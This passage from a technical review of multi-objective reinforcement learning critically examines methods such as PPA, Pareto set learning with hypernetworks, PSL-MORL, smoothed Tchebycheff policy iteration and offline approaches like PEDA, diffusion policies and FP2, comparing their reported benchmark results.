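| Grid | 3.32 | 3.15 (PGMORL) | 0.65 | 0.55 (PGMORL) | 0.28 | 0.28 (PGMORL) |
| Deep Sea Treasure | 40.12 | 39.35 (PGMORL) | 0.75 | 0.55 (CN-OLS) | 0.21 | 0.24 (PGMORL) |
| Super Mario | 1442 | 1401 (PGMORL) | 0.64 | 0.59 (PGMORL) | 0.27 | 0.26 (PGMORL) |
| Humanoid | 5.15 | 5.18 (CN-DER) | 0.55 | 0.54 (Envelope) | 0.48 | 0.41 (Envelope) |
| Hopper | 3.73 | 3.74 (PGMORL) | 0.70 | 0.52 (PGMORL) | 0.25 | 0.22 (Envelope) |
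| HalfCheetah | 5.68 | 5.77 (PGMORL) | 0.62 | 0.55 (PGMORL) | 0.31 | 0.22 (Envelope) |
| Ant | 6.45 | 6.35 (PGMORL) | 0.52 | 0.44 (Envelope) | 0.55 | 0.55 (PGMORL) |

Kyriakis and colleagues' claim that PPA "systematically outperforms all other baselines across all domains" is true only for dominance. PPA trails on hypervolume for three of the four robots, and on utility it loses once and ties twice. The published table has no standard deviations, so readers cannot tell which of the small differences are real.

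Algorithm 1, which lacks the adaptation loss, has a lower hypervolume than every other method in all seven domains, for example 2.23 on Hopper and 4.18 on HalfCheetah. The common ascent direction alone was therefore not enough to produce good results here, and any gains PPA makes come from the added loss.

Kyriakis and colleagues also do not explain why they report PFA results only for the grid and Deep Sea Treasure. Envelope Q-learning and the other two Q-networks choose from a list of actions, but the robots have continuous controls, and the paper does not explain how the methods were adapted.

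### Pairwise dominance depends on the company

PPA leads most consistently on a measure that Kyriakis and colleagues define themselves. For each pair of agents, they sample a trajectory from each and calculate the fraction of time steps at which the first agent's reward vector dominates the second's. They then average each agent's results over its opponents.

An agent's average depends on its opponents. Suppose X dominates Y on 60% of steps and Y dominates X on 30%, so X ranks first. If a third agent, Z, is added, and X dominates Z on 40% of steps while Y dominates Z on 90%, the averages become 50% for X and 60% for Y. The ranking flips although neither X nor Y has changed. Kyriakis and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers hold only for their own set of agents and need recalculating for any other. That set includes the version of PPA without the adaptation loss, which is among the weakest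 agents in most domains and gives the others an easy opponent.

The reported values are also hard to reconcile with the definition. On the simple grid, every agent receives (0, −0.1) on almost every step, so step-by-step comparisons would nearly always end in a tie. Yet the average dominance ranges from 0.33 to 0.65. Perhaps the comparison used accumulated rewards instead. Even then, two agents cannot dominate each other at the same time, so the two values for any pair sum to at most 1, and the averages can sum to at most 3.5 for seven agents and 3 for six. The published averages sum to 3.55 for the seven agents on the grid and 3.04 for the six on Hopper, slightly more than rounding can explain. The averages may include agents missing from the table, such as those with fixed weights.

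### Hypervolume and utility for a single policy

Hypervolume normally measures a set of policies, but PPA learns one. In the mining example, with the reference point (−2, −2), the coin toss between A and C has a hypervolume of 7 × 7 = 49, while the three sites together have 60. Kyriakis and colleagues define hypervolume for an approximate front and a reference vector, but specify neither for PPA. They also plot an entire front for PPA in Deep Sea Treasure. Its points could come from separate training runs, versions saved during training, or single episodes of one stochastic policy, and the comparison with PGMORL's archive would mean something different in each case.

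The PGMORL hypervolumes in PPA's table most likely come from *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, not from new runs. The values for HalfCheetah (5.77), Ant (6.35) and Hopper (3.74) are identical to those in the earlier paper, and the value for Humanoid (4.65) differs by 0.01. But the tasks differ. The original ant ran in two directions at once, and 3.74 is the hypervolume for the three-objective Hopper, in units of ten billion. PPA's table omits these multipliers and lists the Hopper result beside two-objective hypervolumes. If the figures do come from the earlier paper, PPA's narrow loss on Hopper and narrow win on Ant are both weak evidence of how the two methods compare.

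The utility measure is biased the other way, toward methods with one policy. As defined, it averages the weighted sums of one trajectory's rewards over random preference vectors, so the agent's behavior stays the same while the preferences vary. PGMORL and Envelope Q-learning therefore don't score higher for being able to offer each user a different policy. In the mining example, a company that can choose between A and C after learning its preferences averages 7.5, but one that must choose one site beforehand averages at most 5.

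With preferences drawn uniformly, the measure for two objectives also reduces to the average reward under equal weights. The agent with fixed weights of (0.5, 0.5) trains on the same quantity, apart from discounting and reward scaling, yet PPA scored higher than that agent on all four robots. This would be a useful result if it held up, because it would mean the adaptation loss helps a network find better policies for the same goal. But the higher scores could also come from differences in tuning, which Xin and colleagues found to be a common problem in such comparisons.

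### When preferences change

A finished PPA policy does not take a preference vector as input. Kyriakis and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained for one preference distribution is generally not optimal for another and needs fine-tuning. They expect the old policy to be a good enough starting point to avoid retraining from scratch, but they leave testing this to future work. The "adaptation" in the method's name therefore happens during training.

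Hu and Luo therefore classify PPA as a single-policy method. They call it easy to implement but list the need to fine-tune or retrain as its weakness. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares fine-tuning with training from scratch, a kind of test that PPA lacks. On one recorded dataset for the ant, its policy reached a hypervolume of 5.70 million on unseen preferences without further training and 5.83 million after fine-tuning, compared with 5.04 million for training from scratch.

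No one seems to have independently reproduced PPA's results. Hu and Luo discuss PPA but do not run it, and compare their own method with PGMORL, MOEA/D and PFA. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also leaves out PPA. It uses the same three baselines, plus separate runs for each weighting and a method that adapts one general policy to different weights.

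## One network for the whole front: Pareto set learning

Xi Lin's 2019 method trains a separate network for each region of the front, so a user whose preferred trade-off lies between two regions has to accept a nearby trade-off or train another network. Pareto set learning instead trains one network that takes a preference vector and returns a complete solution for it. Training draws preference vectors at random so that the network learns to return good solutions for all of them.

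### Generating a network from a preference vector

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Controllable Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, built this function as a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. The generated network, called the main network, does the actual task, such as identifying two overlapping digits. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random preference vector p.
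2. Feed p to the hypernetwork, which generates the main network's parameters.
3. Run the main network on a batch of images and compute the loss for each task.
4. Combine the gradients of these losses into one direction and use it to update the hypernetwork.

Lin and colleagues tried two rules for the last step. The first uses p as linear weights. The second adapts the wedge-shaped regions of the 2019 method by treating p as a direction in loss space, drawing three random reference directions, and requiring the losses to lie closer in angle to p than to any of the three. The smallest-norm rule then finds a step that lowers all the losses and any violated constraints. On an artificial problem with a concave front, the second rule recovered the whole curve, while linear weights were accurate only near its ends.

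A hypernetwork can easily be far larger than the main network it generates. If its last hidden layer has 100 units and the main network has 32,000 parameters, an ordinary output layer needs 3.2 million weights. For a main network with 25 million parameters, it needs 2.5 billion. Lin and colleagues reduce the number of weights by chunking. The hypernetwork generates the parameters in pieces and reuses the same output layer for many of them, with a learned code as an extra input to identify the piece. Their complete model for street scenes had 26 million parameters, compared with 25 million for an ordinary network, and took 99 milliseconds per batch instead of 71. For a larger pretrained network, they generated only the last few layers and the task-specific parts, but the total still rose from 56 to 96 million parameters.

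On two of three datasets of overlaid image pairs, a single model with 34,000 parameters matched or beat about a hundred separate networks with 3.2 million parameters in total. On the third, which mixed digits with clothing, its hypervolume was 15.23, compared with 15.63 for the separate networks. On all three, it beat Pareto HyperNetwork, a similar method that Aviv Navon and colleagues developed independently. Lin and colleagues tuned Pareto HyperNetwork themselves but could not get it to match their model. They suspect that its hypernetwork, with 3.2 million parameters, was too large to train well.

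In another test, the model learned 20 image-classification tasks and reached an average accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 80.5% for the best conventional method. However, Lin and colleagues changed the preference vector to favor whichever task they were testing, while each conventional network used one compromise for all 20. The result is relevant for a program that needs one task at a time, but it doesn't show that the hypernetwork finds better compromises.

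### A routing solver that takes preferences

Lin, Yang and Zhang applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Pareto Set Learning for Neural Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2022). Their main test is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. In the multi-objective version, each pair of cities has several distances, which could stand for travel time and road tolls. A tour that is short by one measure may be long by another. The number of Pareto-optimal tours can grow exponentially with the number of cities, so listing them all is impractical.

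The solver builds a tour one city at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the map with the partial tour, and the action is the choice of the next city. The network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts each city on the map into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that describes the city in relation to the others. The decoder combines the embeddings of the first and latest cities on the tour, compares the result with every unvisited city, and turns the comparisons into probabilities of choosing each city next. Cities already on the tour get a probability of zero, so every tour is valid.

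Only the decoder depends on the preference vector. A small hypernetwork with two hidden layers takes the vector and generates the decoder's four weight matrices. The encoder, which holds 1.2 million of the model's 1.4 million parameters, is the same for all preferences, so it runs once per map. Each further preference requires only another run of the small decoder.

### Scoring each tour before averaging

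Lin and colleagues train the solver with a Tchebycheff cost. For a tour with lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, and a preference vector λ, the cost is

L(tour | λ) = the largest of λᵢ · |Lᵢ − (zᵢ − ε)|

where zᵢ is an ideal length for objective i and ε is a small margin. Training minimizes the average of this cost over sampled tours, so it uses the criterion of expected scalarized returns.

A random choice between two lopsided tours therefore does not score better for being balanced on average. In the mining example, the coin toss likewise did worse than the mixed site B when each episode counted separately. Scoring each tour separately suits a driver, who follows only one.

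The Bellman equation doesn't hold for Tchebycheff scores, but the routing solver can do without it, because it computes the cost only for complete tours and REINFORCE needs nothing more. At each training step, Lin and colleagues draw one preference vector and 64 random maps. For each map, they sample as many tours as there are cities, starting from randomly chosen cities, and move the parameters against the gradient

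average of (L(tour | λ) − b) · ∇ log p(tour)

where p(tour) is the probability of the tour under the current policy. The baseline b is the average cost of the tours sampled for the same map and preference vector. Tours that cost less than b become more likely, and tours that cost more become less likely. A baseline shared across preferences would work badly because typical costs differ. If only the first length counts, a good tour can cost almost nothing, while at equal weights even the best tour usually has a substantial cost. Drawing two or four preference vectors per step instead of one made no difference to the results.

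### Results against separate networks and a specialist solver

For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained 101 separate networks of the same design, each for one fixed preference vector. Together they had 131.3 million parameters, almost 94 times as many as the single network. The table shows how far each method's hypervolume falls below that of the single network with augmentation, on problems with two objectives. A negative number means a larger hypervolume, and the times are for 200 maps. With augmentation, the solver also works on flipped and rotated copies of the map, which have the same best tours, and keeps the best result.

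| Method | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | Time, 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with augmentation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12 min |
| Single network | 0.19% | 1.80% | 0.60% | 16 s |
| 101 separate networks | 0.22% | 1.72% | 0.72% | 18 s |
| LKH with linear weights | 2.44% | −0.26% | −0.58% | 3.1 h |
| MOEA/D | 7.82% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 3.7 h |

The single network does about as well as the 101 separate ones. At the end of the front where only one length counts, its tours of 100 cities had an average length of 7.82, the same as those of a network trained for that objective alone. An exact solver's tours averaged 7.76.

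LKH is a specialist program for the ordinary traveling salesman problem. A weighted sum of two distances is another distance, so LKH can solve the problem for any linear weighting. It beats the network with augmentation by 0.26% at 50 cities and 0.58% at 100, and its lead at 100 cities is about 1.2% without augmentation. The network is faster. LKH trails at 20 cities, probably because weighted sums miss the tours in the dents of the front. Lin and colleagues give this explanation for a similar result on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. An exact algorithm applied to each weighting fell 2% to 3% below the network on that problem.

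With three objectives, the network can use its speed to try many more preference vectors. On 100 cities, LKH was still slightly ahead when both methods used 105 vectors. With 10,011 vectors, the network took 33 minutes and overtook LKH, whose hypervolume was 4% lower. At its measured speed, LKH would take about two weeks to solve for that many vectors. The network gains by covering the front more densely, since its individual tours are no better. This helps users who want to explore the options, but not those who already know the right weights, since they need only one tour.

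The single network beat the separate networks most clearly in vehicle routing, where the objectives are the total distance and the length of the longest route. With 100 customers, its result was 0.5% below that of the augmented version, while the separate networks' result was 3.0% below. Part of this gap may come from how Lin and colleagues trained the separate networks. They trained the first one fully, then adapted each of the others from its neighbor with only five rounds of training, and they acknowledge that more rounds might help. The two objectives also have very different scales, so evenly spaced preference vectors mostly produced solutions with a short total distance, and covering the rest of the front took many more vectors.

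### Training cost and the missing guarantee

Training the single network took 200 rounds of 100,000 random maps each. For maps of 100 cities, each round took about ten minutes on one graphics card, so the whole run took about 33 hours. The 101 separate networks needed 700 rounds in total. The single network therefore reduces training by a factor of 3.5, much less than it reduces storage.

The training maps all had evenly scattered cities. Lin and colleagues also tested the network on six published maps with 100 unevenly placed cities, for which the exact fronts are known. The network's hypervolume was 2.0% to 2.4% below the exact value. Augmentation and up to ten minutes of extra training on each map reduced the gap to between 1.2% and 1.5%, while LKH was within 1% on all six.

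Lin and colleagues say they cannot guarantee convergence, but they prove that if, for every preference vector, the network's tour is at most 1 + ε times as long as the best tour on each objective, then the generated tours approximate the whole front to within the same factor. Meeting this condition is most of the difficulty. The problem for a single preference vector can already be NP-hard, and a network that does well on its training maps may do worse on new ones.

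### PSL-MORL: generated policies for robots

*Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* brings the approach to robot control with PSL-MORL. Its hypernetwork generates the parameters of a policy network, which then acts in the simulator. PSL-MORL goes back to linear weights, so it searches only for the convex coverage set, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Generating all the parameters directly made training unstable, so PSL-MORL blends them with an ordinary set of policy parameters that is the same for every preference vector:

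θ = (1 − α) θ₁ + α φ(w)

Here θ₁ is the shared set, φ(w) is the hypernetwork's output for the preference vector w, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Training updates both θ₁ and the hypernetwork. In effect, the robot has one common policy, which the hypernetwork adjusts for each preference vector.

The table compares average hypervolumes over six runs on tasks with two objectives. PD-MORL, the closest competitor, is a single policy network that takes the preference vector as an input. The last column shows the hypernetwork without blending.

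| Task | PGMORL | PD-MORL | PSL-MORL | Without blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 4.82 | 5.41 | 5.36 | 1.47 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.77 | 5.89 | 5.92 | 4.65 |
| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.35 | 7.48 | 8.63 | 1.39 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.57 | 3.21 | 3.22 | 2.11 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 2.02 | 1.88 | 1.95 | 0.83 |

PSL-MORL has the best average rank, but only its 15% lead over PD-MORL on Ant is large. It loses to PD-MORL on Walker2d, and on Hopper it loses to both PGMORL and MOEA/D, which reached 2.03. The paper gives no standard deviations for these results. The PGMORL and MOEA/D figures match to the last digit those that Xu and colleagues published in 2020 on all five tasks, so they probably come from the earlier paper and not from new runs.

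Without blending, the hypernetwork fails badly on most tasks. Adding the two sets of parameters also does much worse than blending them, with a hypervolume of 4.27 on Ant. A sum can represent the same policies as a blend if both parts are free to grow or shrink during training, so the blend must help by making the policies easier to find. α was chosen separately for each benchmark by trying several values, so a new task would probably need the same search.

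This also weakens the theoretical case for the method. The paper proves that PSL-MORL has a higher Rademacher complexity than PD-MORL, which means it can fit a wider variety of functions. But the version without blending also has a hypernetwork, and it performed far worse than PD-MORL.

The paper also tested PSL-MORL on Fruit Tree Navigation. On the smallest tree, which has 32 fruits, PSL-MORL, PD-MORL and Envelope Q-learning all had a hypervolume of 6,920.58. The paper reports that PD-MORL and Envelope Q-learning found only one policy each. But one fruit has a smaller hypervolume than a set that contains it and other nondominated fruits, so the three methods more likely found the same set. On the largest tree, PSL-MORL's hypervolume was 3% higher than PD-MORL's (11,786 against 11,420).

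### Do similar preferences have similar solutions?

All these methods assume that one network can follow the best solution as the preferences change. The usual networks are continuous, so a small enough change in the preference vector changes their output only slightly. If the best solution jumps, the network still has to pass through the outputs in between, which may be poor under every preference. Xu and colleagues saw something similar when they blended walkers with different gaits.

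Linear weights can cause such jumps even when the front has no gaps. In the mining example with randomization, the front is the straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0). The table compares the best returns under linear weights with those under the smoothed Tchebycheff score that Kubo and colleagues use. Here the score uses an ideal point of (11, 11) and a smoothing parameter of 1.

| Weight on the first mineral | Best under linear weights | Best under smoothed Tchebycheff |
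|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | (0, 10) | (1.8, 8.2) |
| 0.49 | (0, 10) | (4.8, 5.2) |
| 0.51 | (10, 0) | (5.2, 4.8) |
| 0.70 | (10, 0) | (8.2, 1.8) |

As the weight changes from 0.49 to 0.51, the linear solution moves from one end of the front to the other, while the smoothed one moves by about 0.3 on each objective.

The smoothed score of a return vector V is

u(V, w) = −τ · log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ (Iᵢ − Vᵢ) / τ )

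where I is the ideal point and τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary Tchebycheff score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. Maximizing u is the same as minimizing the sum inside the logarithm. Each term of that sum curves strictly upward in its own objective, so the whole sum is strictly convex. If two different return vectors tied for the minimum, the point halfway between them would have a lower sum. That point is also attainable, because the return vectors of stochastic policies form a convex set. There can therefore be only one best return vector. It is also Pareto optimal, because raising any objective raises the score.

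Kubo and colleagues also prove that every point on the front is the best one for some strictly positive preference vector. They show that the best return vector is Lipschitz continuous in the preferences, meaning that the distance between two best return vectors is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their preference vectors. The proof requires every weight to stay above some positive minimum and the ideal point to lie strictly above every attainable return.

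In the mining example, with a minimum weight of 0.1, the constant in the proof is about 65 million. The bound would allow a change of 0.01 in the preference vector to move the returns by up to 650,000 units, although the front is only 14 units long. The theorem therefore rules out jumps but gives no useful estimate of how fast the solution moves. It also doesn't guarantee that solutions are spread evenly along the front, and in the example every weight above about 0.8 leads to the same end.

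The theorem holds only for finite (tabular) models. It also concerns the utility of average returns, so it doesn't cover the routing solver, which scores individual tours. In routing, one tour is best over a range of preferences, and beyond that range a different tour is best. A continuous network can still reproduce this switch because it outputs probabilities, and a tiny change in them can make a different city the most likely next stop.

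### From continuous returns to continuous policies

With a single network, the policy must also change gradually. Continuous returns do not ensure this, because very different policies can have similar returns. Kubo and colleagues address this with Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration (CMDPI). Each round, the algorithm calculates how much the smoothed score would rise with a small gain on each objective and uses these slopes as linear weights. It then improves the policy for the weighted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The weights stay fixed within a round, so the weighted rewards add up over time and the usual Bellman methods apply.

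The update multiplies each action's old probability by an exponential of its estimated value, then rescales the results to sum to one. These operations are continuous, so if the starting policy varies continuously with the preferences and gives every action some probability, the policy stays continuous after any finite number of rounds. The gap to the best score shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds. Kubo and colleagues leave open whether the policies that the algorithm approaches in the limit are also continuous.

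Their neural version takes the preference vector as an ordinary input instead of using a hypernetwork. On eight tasks with discrete actions, its average hypervolume rank among six methods was 1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear weights and 4.12 for C-MORL. Its average rank for expected utility was 3.12, close to the next-best method's 3.38, with an uncertainty of about 0.5 in each. On simulated robots, the penalty for moving away from the previous policy was hard to implement stably, so Kubo and colleagues tested a simpler version without it. Among methods that do not learn a model of the environment, this version tied with COLA, another recent method, for the best hypervolume rank and ranked just behind it on expected utility.

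## Learning trade-offs from recorded behavior: offline methods

Almost all the reinforcement learning methods described so far learn by trying actions in a simulator. A hospital or carmaker may not have a simulator it trusts, and it can't try out a half-trained policy on patients or public roads. But it may have years of records. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards, without collecting new data.

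Learning from recorded behavior is difficult even with one objective. The records can correct a critic's predictions only for the actions they contain. Some of its predictions for other actions are too high, and a policy that maximizes predicted return favors those actions. In a simulator, the agent would try an overrated action, get a low return and correct the estimate, but offline it can't try the action, so the error remains. Many methods therefore penalize the policy for departing from the recorded actions.

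With several objectives, this penalty can be a problem because it favors imitating the recorded actions, which reflect priorities that may be unknown and may differ from those now wanted. For example, if a taxi firm's drivers always hurried, their logs are much more useful for learning to drive fast than for learning to save fuel. The recorded rewards are still useful because a reward vector is valid under any weights, which is why Envelope Q-learning could reuse old experience.

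### Asking for a return

Return conditioning avoids value estimates by turning the records into an ordinary prediction task. For each recorded step, a network learns to predict the action the agent took from the state and the return still to come. To use the network, someone enters the current state and the return they want.

Mathieu Reymond, Eugenio Bargiacchi and Ann Nowé applied this idea to return vectors in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022). Their agent still gathers its own experience. It repeatedly asks for a little more than the best returns it has found, acts, and trains on whatever it gets. Because the request is a return vector and not a set of weights, a user can ask for a point in a dent of the front. The mining company could request (4, 4) and get the mixed site B. (Some developers of language models similarly write target rewards into the prompt.)

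Return conditioning can favor actions that earned high returns by luck. Suppose a risky action earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, while a safe action always earns 6. Every record with a return of 10 contains the risky action, so a network conditioned on a return of 10 will choose it and average 5. Users also have to know which returns are attainable. If the mining company requests (10, 10), which no record matches, the network's response is unpredictable.

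Baiting Zhu, Meihua Dang and Aditya Grover (2023) reduced the second problem with Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents (PEDA), which train entirely on recorded data. The network takes a preference vector and a target return vector. The user supplies only the preferences, and a linear regression fitted to good recorded trajectories predicts the target return vector. One version, MODT(P), is a transformer that uses the recent history, and another, MORvS(P), is a simpler feed-forward network. Training either version requires the preference vector behind every recorded trajectory.

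Zhu and colleagues also built D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million demonstrations from six simulated robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. The expert datasets record the behavior of policies trained with PGMORL, and the amateur datasets add randomly disturbed versions of that behavior. Very little of the data is on the Pareto front. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that only 102 of the 50,000 expert trajectories for the ant task are nondominated, and only 65 of the amateur ones.

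### Demonstrations that contradict the request

Qian Lin, a different researcher from Xi Lin, led two papers on offline learning. The first, by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, does without preference labels. It keeps a critic for the return vector and trains a preference-conditioned policy to maximize

average of [ w · Q(s, a′, w) − κ · (mismatch between a′ and the recorded action) ]

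where a′ is the policy's own action and κ sets the strength of imitation.

To show how imitation can mislead, Lin and colleagues trained two policies on the ant's amateur data, each for speed in only one of the two directions. On the full dataset, both policies ended with nearly the same returns and did worse than the policies that had produced the data. Results improved as they removed trajectories with very different preferences. Weakening the imitation term did not help, and some value estimates then diverged.

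They first filter the data by estimated preference. They divide each trajectory's return vector by its sum, so returns of (300, 100) give estimated preferences of (0.75, 0.25). The policy then learns from a trajectory only under preferences close to this estimate. The estimate is crude, because recording the second reward in units ten times as large would change it to about (0.97, 0.03). It can also mislead when the units are the same. A mining company with preferences of (0.6, 0.4) would choose site A and earn (10, 0), so it would appear to care about only one mineral.

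The second remedy is a more flexible policy. If the recordings show a robot leaning left under one preference and right under another, a policy that minimizes the squared distance to the recorded actions will average the two and produce an action that neither preference led to. A diffusion policy can represent both choices because it starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. On the amateur data for Walker2d, filtering raised the squared-distance policy's hypervolume from 2.63 to 4.99 million, while the diffusion policy's rose only from 4.73 to 4.95 million. Filtering still helped the diffusion policy on the expert Hopper data, raising its hypervolume from 9.6 to 14.6 million.

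The right amount of imitation also varies with the preferences. Lin and colleagues treat imitation as one more objective, so preference weights of (0.6, 0.4) and an imitation weight of 0.5 become the network input (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). After training, the algorithm tunes the imitation weight by running 30 trial episodes for each preference vector. This raised hypervolume on Walker2d from 4.88 million to 4.97 million. But the method is then no longer fully offline, because tuning for the 101 preference vectors in the evaluation takes 3,030 simulator episodes that PEDA did not need.

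The table shows results on the amateur data, with MORvS(P) representing PEDA. The multipliers apply only to hypervolume. Lin and colleagues adapted a baseline from conservative Q-learning, which lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the recorded data.

| Task | Hypervolume: PEDA | Hypervolume: conservative Q-learning | Hypervolume: diffusion policy | Expected utility: PEDA | Expected utility: diffusion policy |
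|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (×10⁶) | 5.81 | 6.28 | 6.15 | 2,150 | 2,280 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 2.79 | 2.94 | 3.11 | 140 | 170 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.74 | 5.59 | 5.72 | 2,100 | 2,260 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 1.68 | 1.84 | 1.88 | 1,400 | 4,060 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 4.93 | 4.15 | 4.97 | 1,710 | 2,010 |

Lin and colleagues write that their approach consistently has the best hypervolume on the amateur data, but their own baseline beats it on Ant. On the expert data, where plain imitation works better, the diffusion policy has a larger hypervolume than PEDA on only two of the five tasks.

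The comparison changes under expected utility, most clearly on Hopper. On the expert Hopper data, PEDA has the larger hypervolume (19.7 against 16.7 million) but a much lower expected utility (1,640 against 2,580). Expected utility counts every response, whereas hypervolume ignores dominated policies, so a network can respond badly to many requests without lowering its hypervolume. The 101 test requests ran from (0, 1) to (1, 0), but the weight on the first objective in the Hopper recordings ranges only from about 0.32 to 0.56, so roughly three-quarters of the requests were outside the data. Lin and colleagues report that, for such requests, most of PEDA's policies on Hopper and Walker2d fell far from the front. This may be partly due to the linear regression, which can predict returns beyond the data that no policy can achieve.

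Lin and colleagues also tested nine existing datasets from single-objective research, recomputing the rewards as speed and energy use. On HalfCheetah recordings from a half-trained policy, the hypervolume was 13.2 million for the recorded trajectories alone, 11.7 million for PEDA and 35.6 million for the diffusion policy. The diffusion policy beat PEDA on all nine datasets, but PEDA was at a disadvantage on these datasets because it had to train on estimated preference labels instead of real ones.

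### Inferring the trade-off from examples

The second paper, by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, infers the preference vector from examples, such as a few drives that a user likes. It first trains a preference-conditioned policy on the full dataset, using either the diffusion method or PEDA. It then freezes the network and looks for the preferences that best explain the demonstrations:

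score(w) = average over demonstrated steps of [ log π(a | s, w) − δ · (critic's error for w)² ] + (1/M) · log prior(w)

Here M is the number of demonstrated steps and δ is a small constant. The first term is high if the policy would probably choose the demonstrated actions under w. The second compares the critic's prediction with the reward that followed plus the predicted value of the next state. A large error suggests that the step is unusual for someone with preferences w. The prior favors preferences that are common in the training data. (PEDA has no critic, so its version omits the second term.)

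The algorithm fits a bell-shaped distribution to these scores with 1,000 gradient updates, drawing 64 preference vectors for each update. Envelope Q-learning searches for hidden preferences in a similar way, but its agent has to act and collect rewards, while this method needs only the examples.

Lin and colleagues used 128 steps from two expert trajectories by default. On D4MORL, the inferred preferences closely followed the true ones, and the policies did about as well as those given the true preferences. With as few as 16 steps, the method still produced a varied set of policies. A simpler alternative cloned the recorded behavior and then fine-tuned the network on the examples, but its policies clustered around the original clone.

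The test conditions were favorable because experts provided the examples and every target preference was within the recorded range. The tests therefore don't cover clumsy demonstrators or unfamiliar trade-offs. Lin and colleagues also did not compare the method with their first paper's estimate, which requires much less computation. Since the demonstrated steps include rewards, one could average those rewards and read off their proportions.

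The same procedure handles safety limits that the user never states. Under standard conditions, limiting a quantity such as time spent in risky areas has the same effect as subtracting the right penalty from the reward for each unit of it. The penalty then acts as one more preference weight. With preferences of (0.6, 0.4) and a penalty of 1 per unit, the full normalized vector is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which the algorithm can infer from safe demonstrations like any other preference vector.

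On a flat front like the mining company's, however, weights cannot single out the best mixture under a limit. If the company wants as much of the first mineral as possible but at least 3 units of the second, its best mixture of sites yields (7, 3). The right weights for this limit are equal, but equal weights give every mixture of A and C the same score.

The policy may break the safety limit if the inferred weight on safety is too low, so Lin and colleagues raise that weight. They use the average of the upper 70% of the fitted distribution instead of its mean, which adds about half a standard deviation. The distribution narrows with more demonstrations, so this margin shrinks.

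Lin and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated navigation tasks with six cost limits each. The diffusion version performed close to a baseline that was given the limits, with similar or higher rewards and few violations. The PEDA version did poorly because it needs accurate return predictions and these datasets contain many bad trajectories. In four further tasks with two objectives and a speed limit, the diffusion version again performed close to the best weights found by searching. Even a few violations would be unacceptable in some applications, and the method does not guarantee that the limits will be met. The 1,000 updates also delay the response to each new user.

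### Pre-training on several robots

*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy* applies the training recipe of large language models to recorded robot behavior. Its policy, FP2, generates short stretches of states and actions with a rectified flow, a relative of diffusion. During training, the program mixes a recorded stretch x with random noise z₀, and the network learns to predict the direction from one to the other:

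input: t·x + (1 − t)·z₀, target: x − z₀

FP2 generates each action by starting from pure noise and following the predicted directions for ten steps, which takes 112 milliseconds.

FP2 takes a preference vector, a target return and optionally a short text such as "strongly prioritize speed over energy efficiency". Instead of using regression to set the target, as PEDA does, FP2 always requests 1 on every objective. It rescales each trajectory's rewards against those of trajectories with similar preferences, so 1 means as good as the best recorded behavior for a similar trade-off.

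FP2 trains in three stages. It first trains on all the available trajectories, good and bad. An added middle stage continues training on only the best ones, which are the nondominated trajectories and those that become nondominated once the first group is removed. For the ant's expert data, this leaves just 264 trajectories. An optional last stage fine-tunes the network on a small amount of data for new preferences or a new robot, with a penalty for large parameter changes.

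On expert data with some preferences missing, the middle stage raised hypervolume on 11 of 12 tasks, for example from 33.9 to 38.1 billion on the three-objective Hopper. Replacing the rectified flow with ordinary diffusion made little difference, so the stages seem to matter more than the type of generator. Oddly, on the amateur data without extreme preferences, the hypervolumes before and after the middle stage are identical on all six tasks, including the reported spreads, so either the stage had no effect there or the table contains an error.

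FP2's median hypervolume advantage over MODULI, an earlier diffusion method, was about 1%, and its front was much denser. Some of FP2's wins depend on using a rerun of MODULI instead of its published results. For the ant without extreme preferences, FP2 scored 6.24 million, which is above the rerun's 6.18 million but below the published 6.36 million.

To test transfer to new robots, the researchers trained FP2 on five tasks and then gave it 1,000 training steps on the sixth. It beat both MODULI and training from scratch on all six tasks. On the ant, it scored 6.13 million, compared with 4.25 million for MODULI and 3.83 million for training from scratch. Even before seeing any ant data, FP2 reached 5.45 million. The ant has 27 state variables and 8 motors, while the other robots have at most 17 and 6, so some of the network's inputs and outputs had never been trained. The paper does not explain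 how the policy could still control the ant. On the two-objective Hopper, FP2 without fine-tuning did slightly worse than training from scratch (12.0 against 13.0 million), although its training tasks included a three-objective Hopper with the same body.

The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate what FP2 learned about trade-offs from what it learned about movement in general. A further test on ten robot-arm tasks does not settle this, because it measured the arm's speed and control cost but not whether the arm completed tasks such as opening a door or pushing a button.

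### Gaps in the data and missing ends

A requested trade-off can be missing from the data because it lies in a gap between recorded preferences or beyond the most extreme ones. The FP2 tests remove 30% of the data in one of these two patterns and then use the missing preferences as requests.

On all six tasks, FP2 without further training had a larger hypervolume in the gaps than a new network trained for 1,000 steps on the missing data. It was less reliable beyond the ends (see the table).

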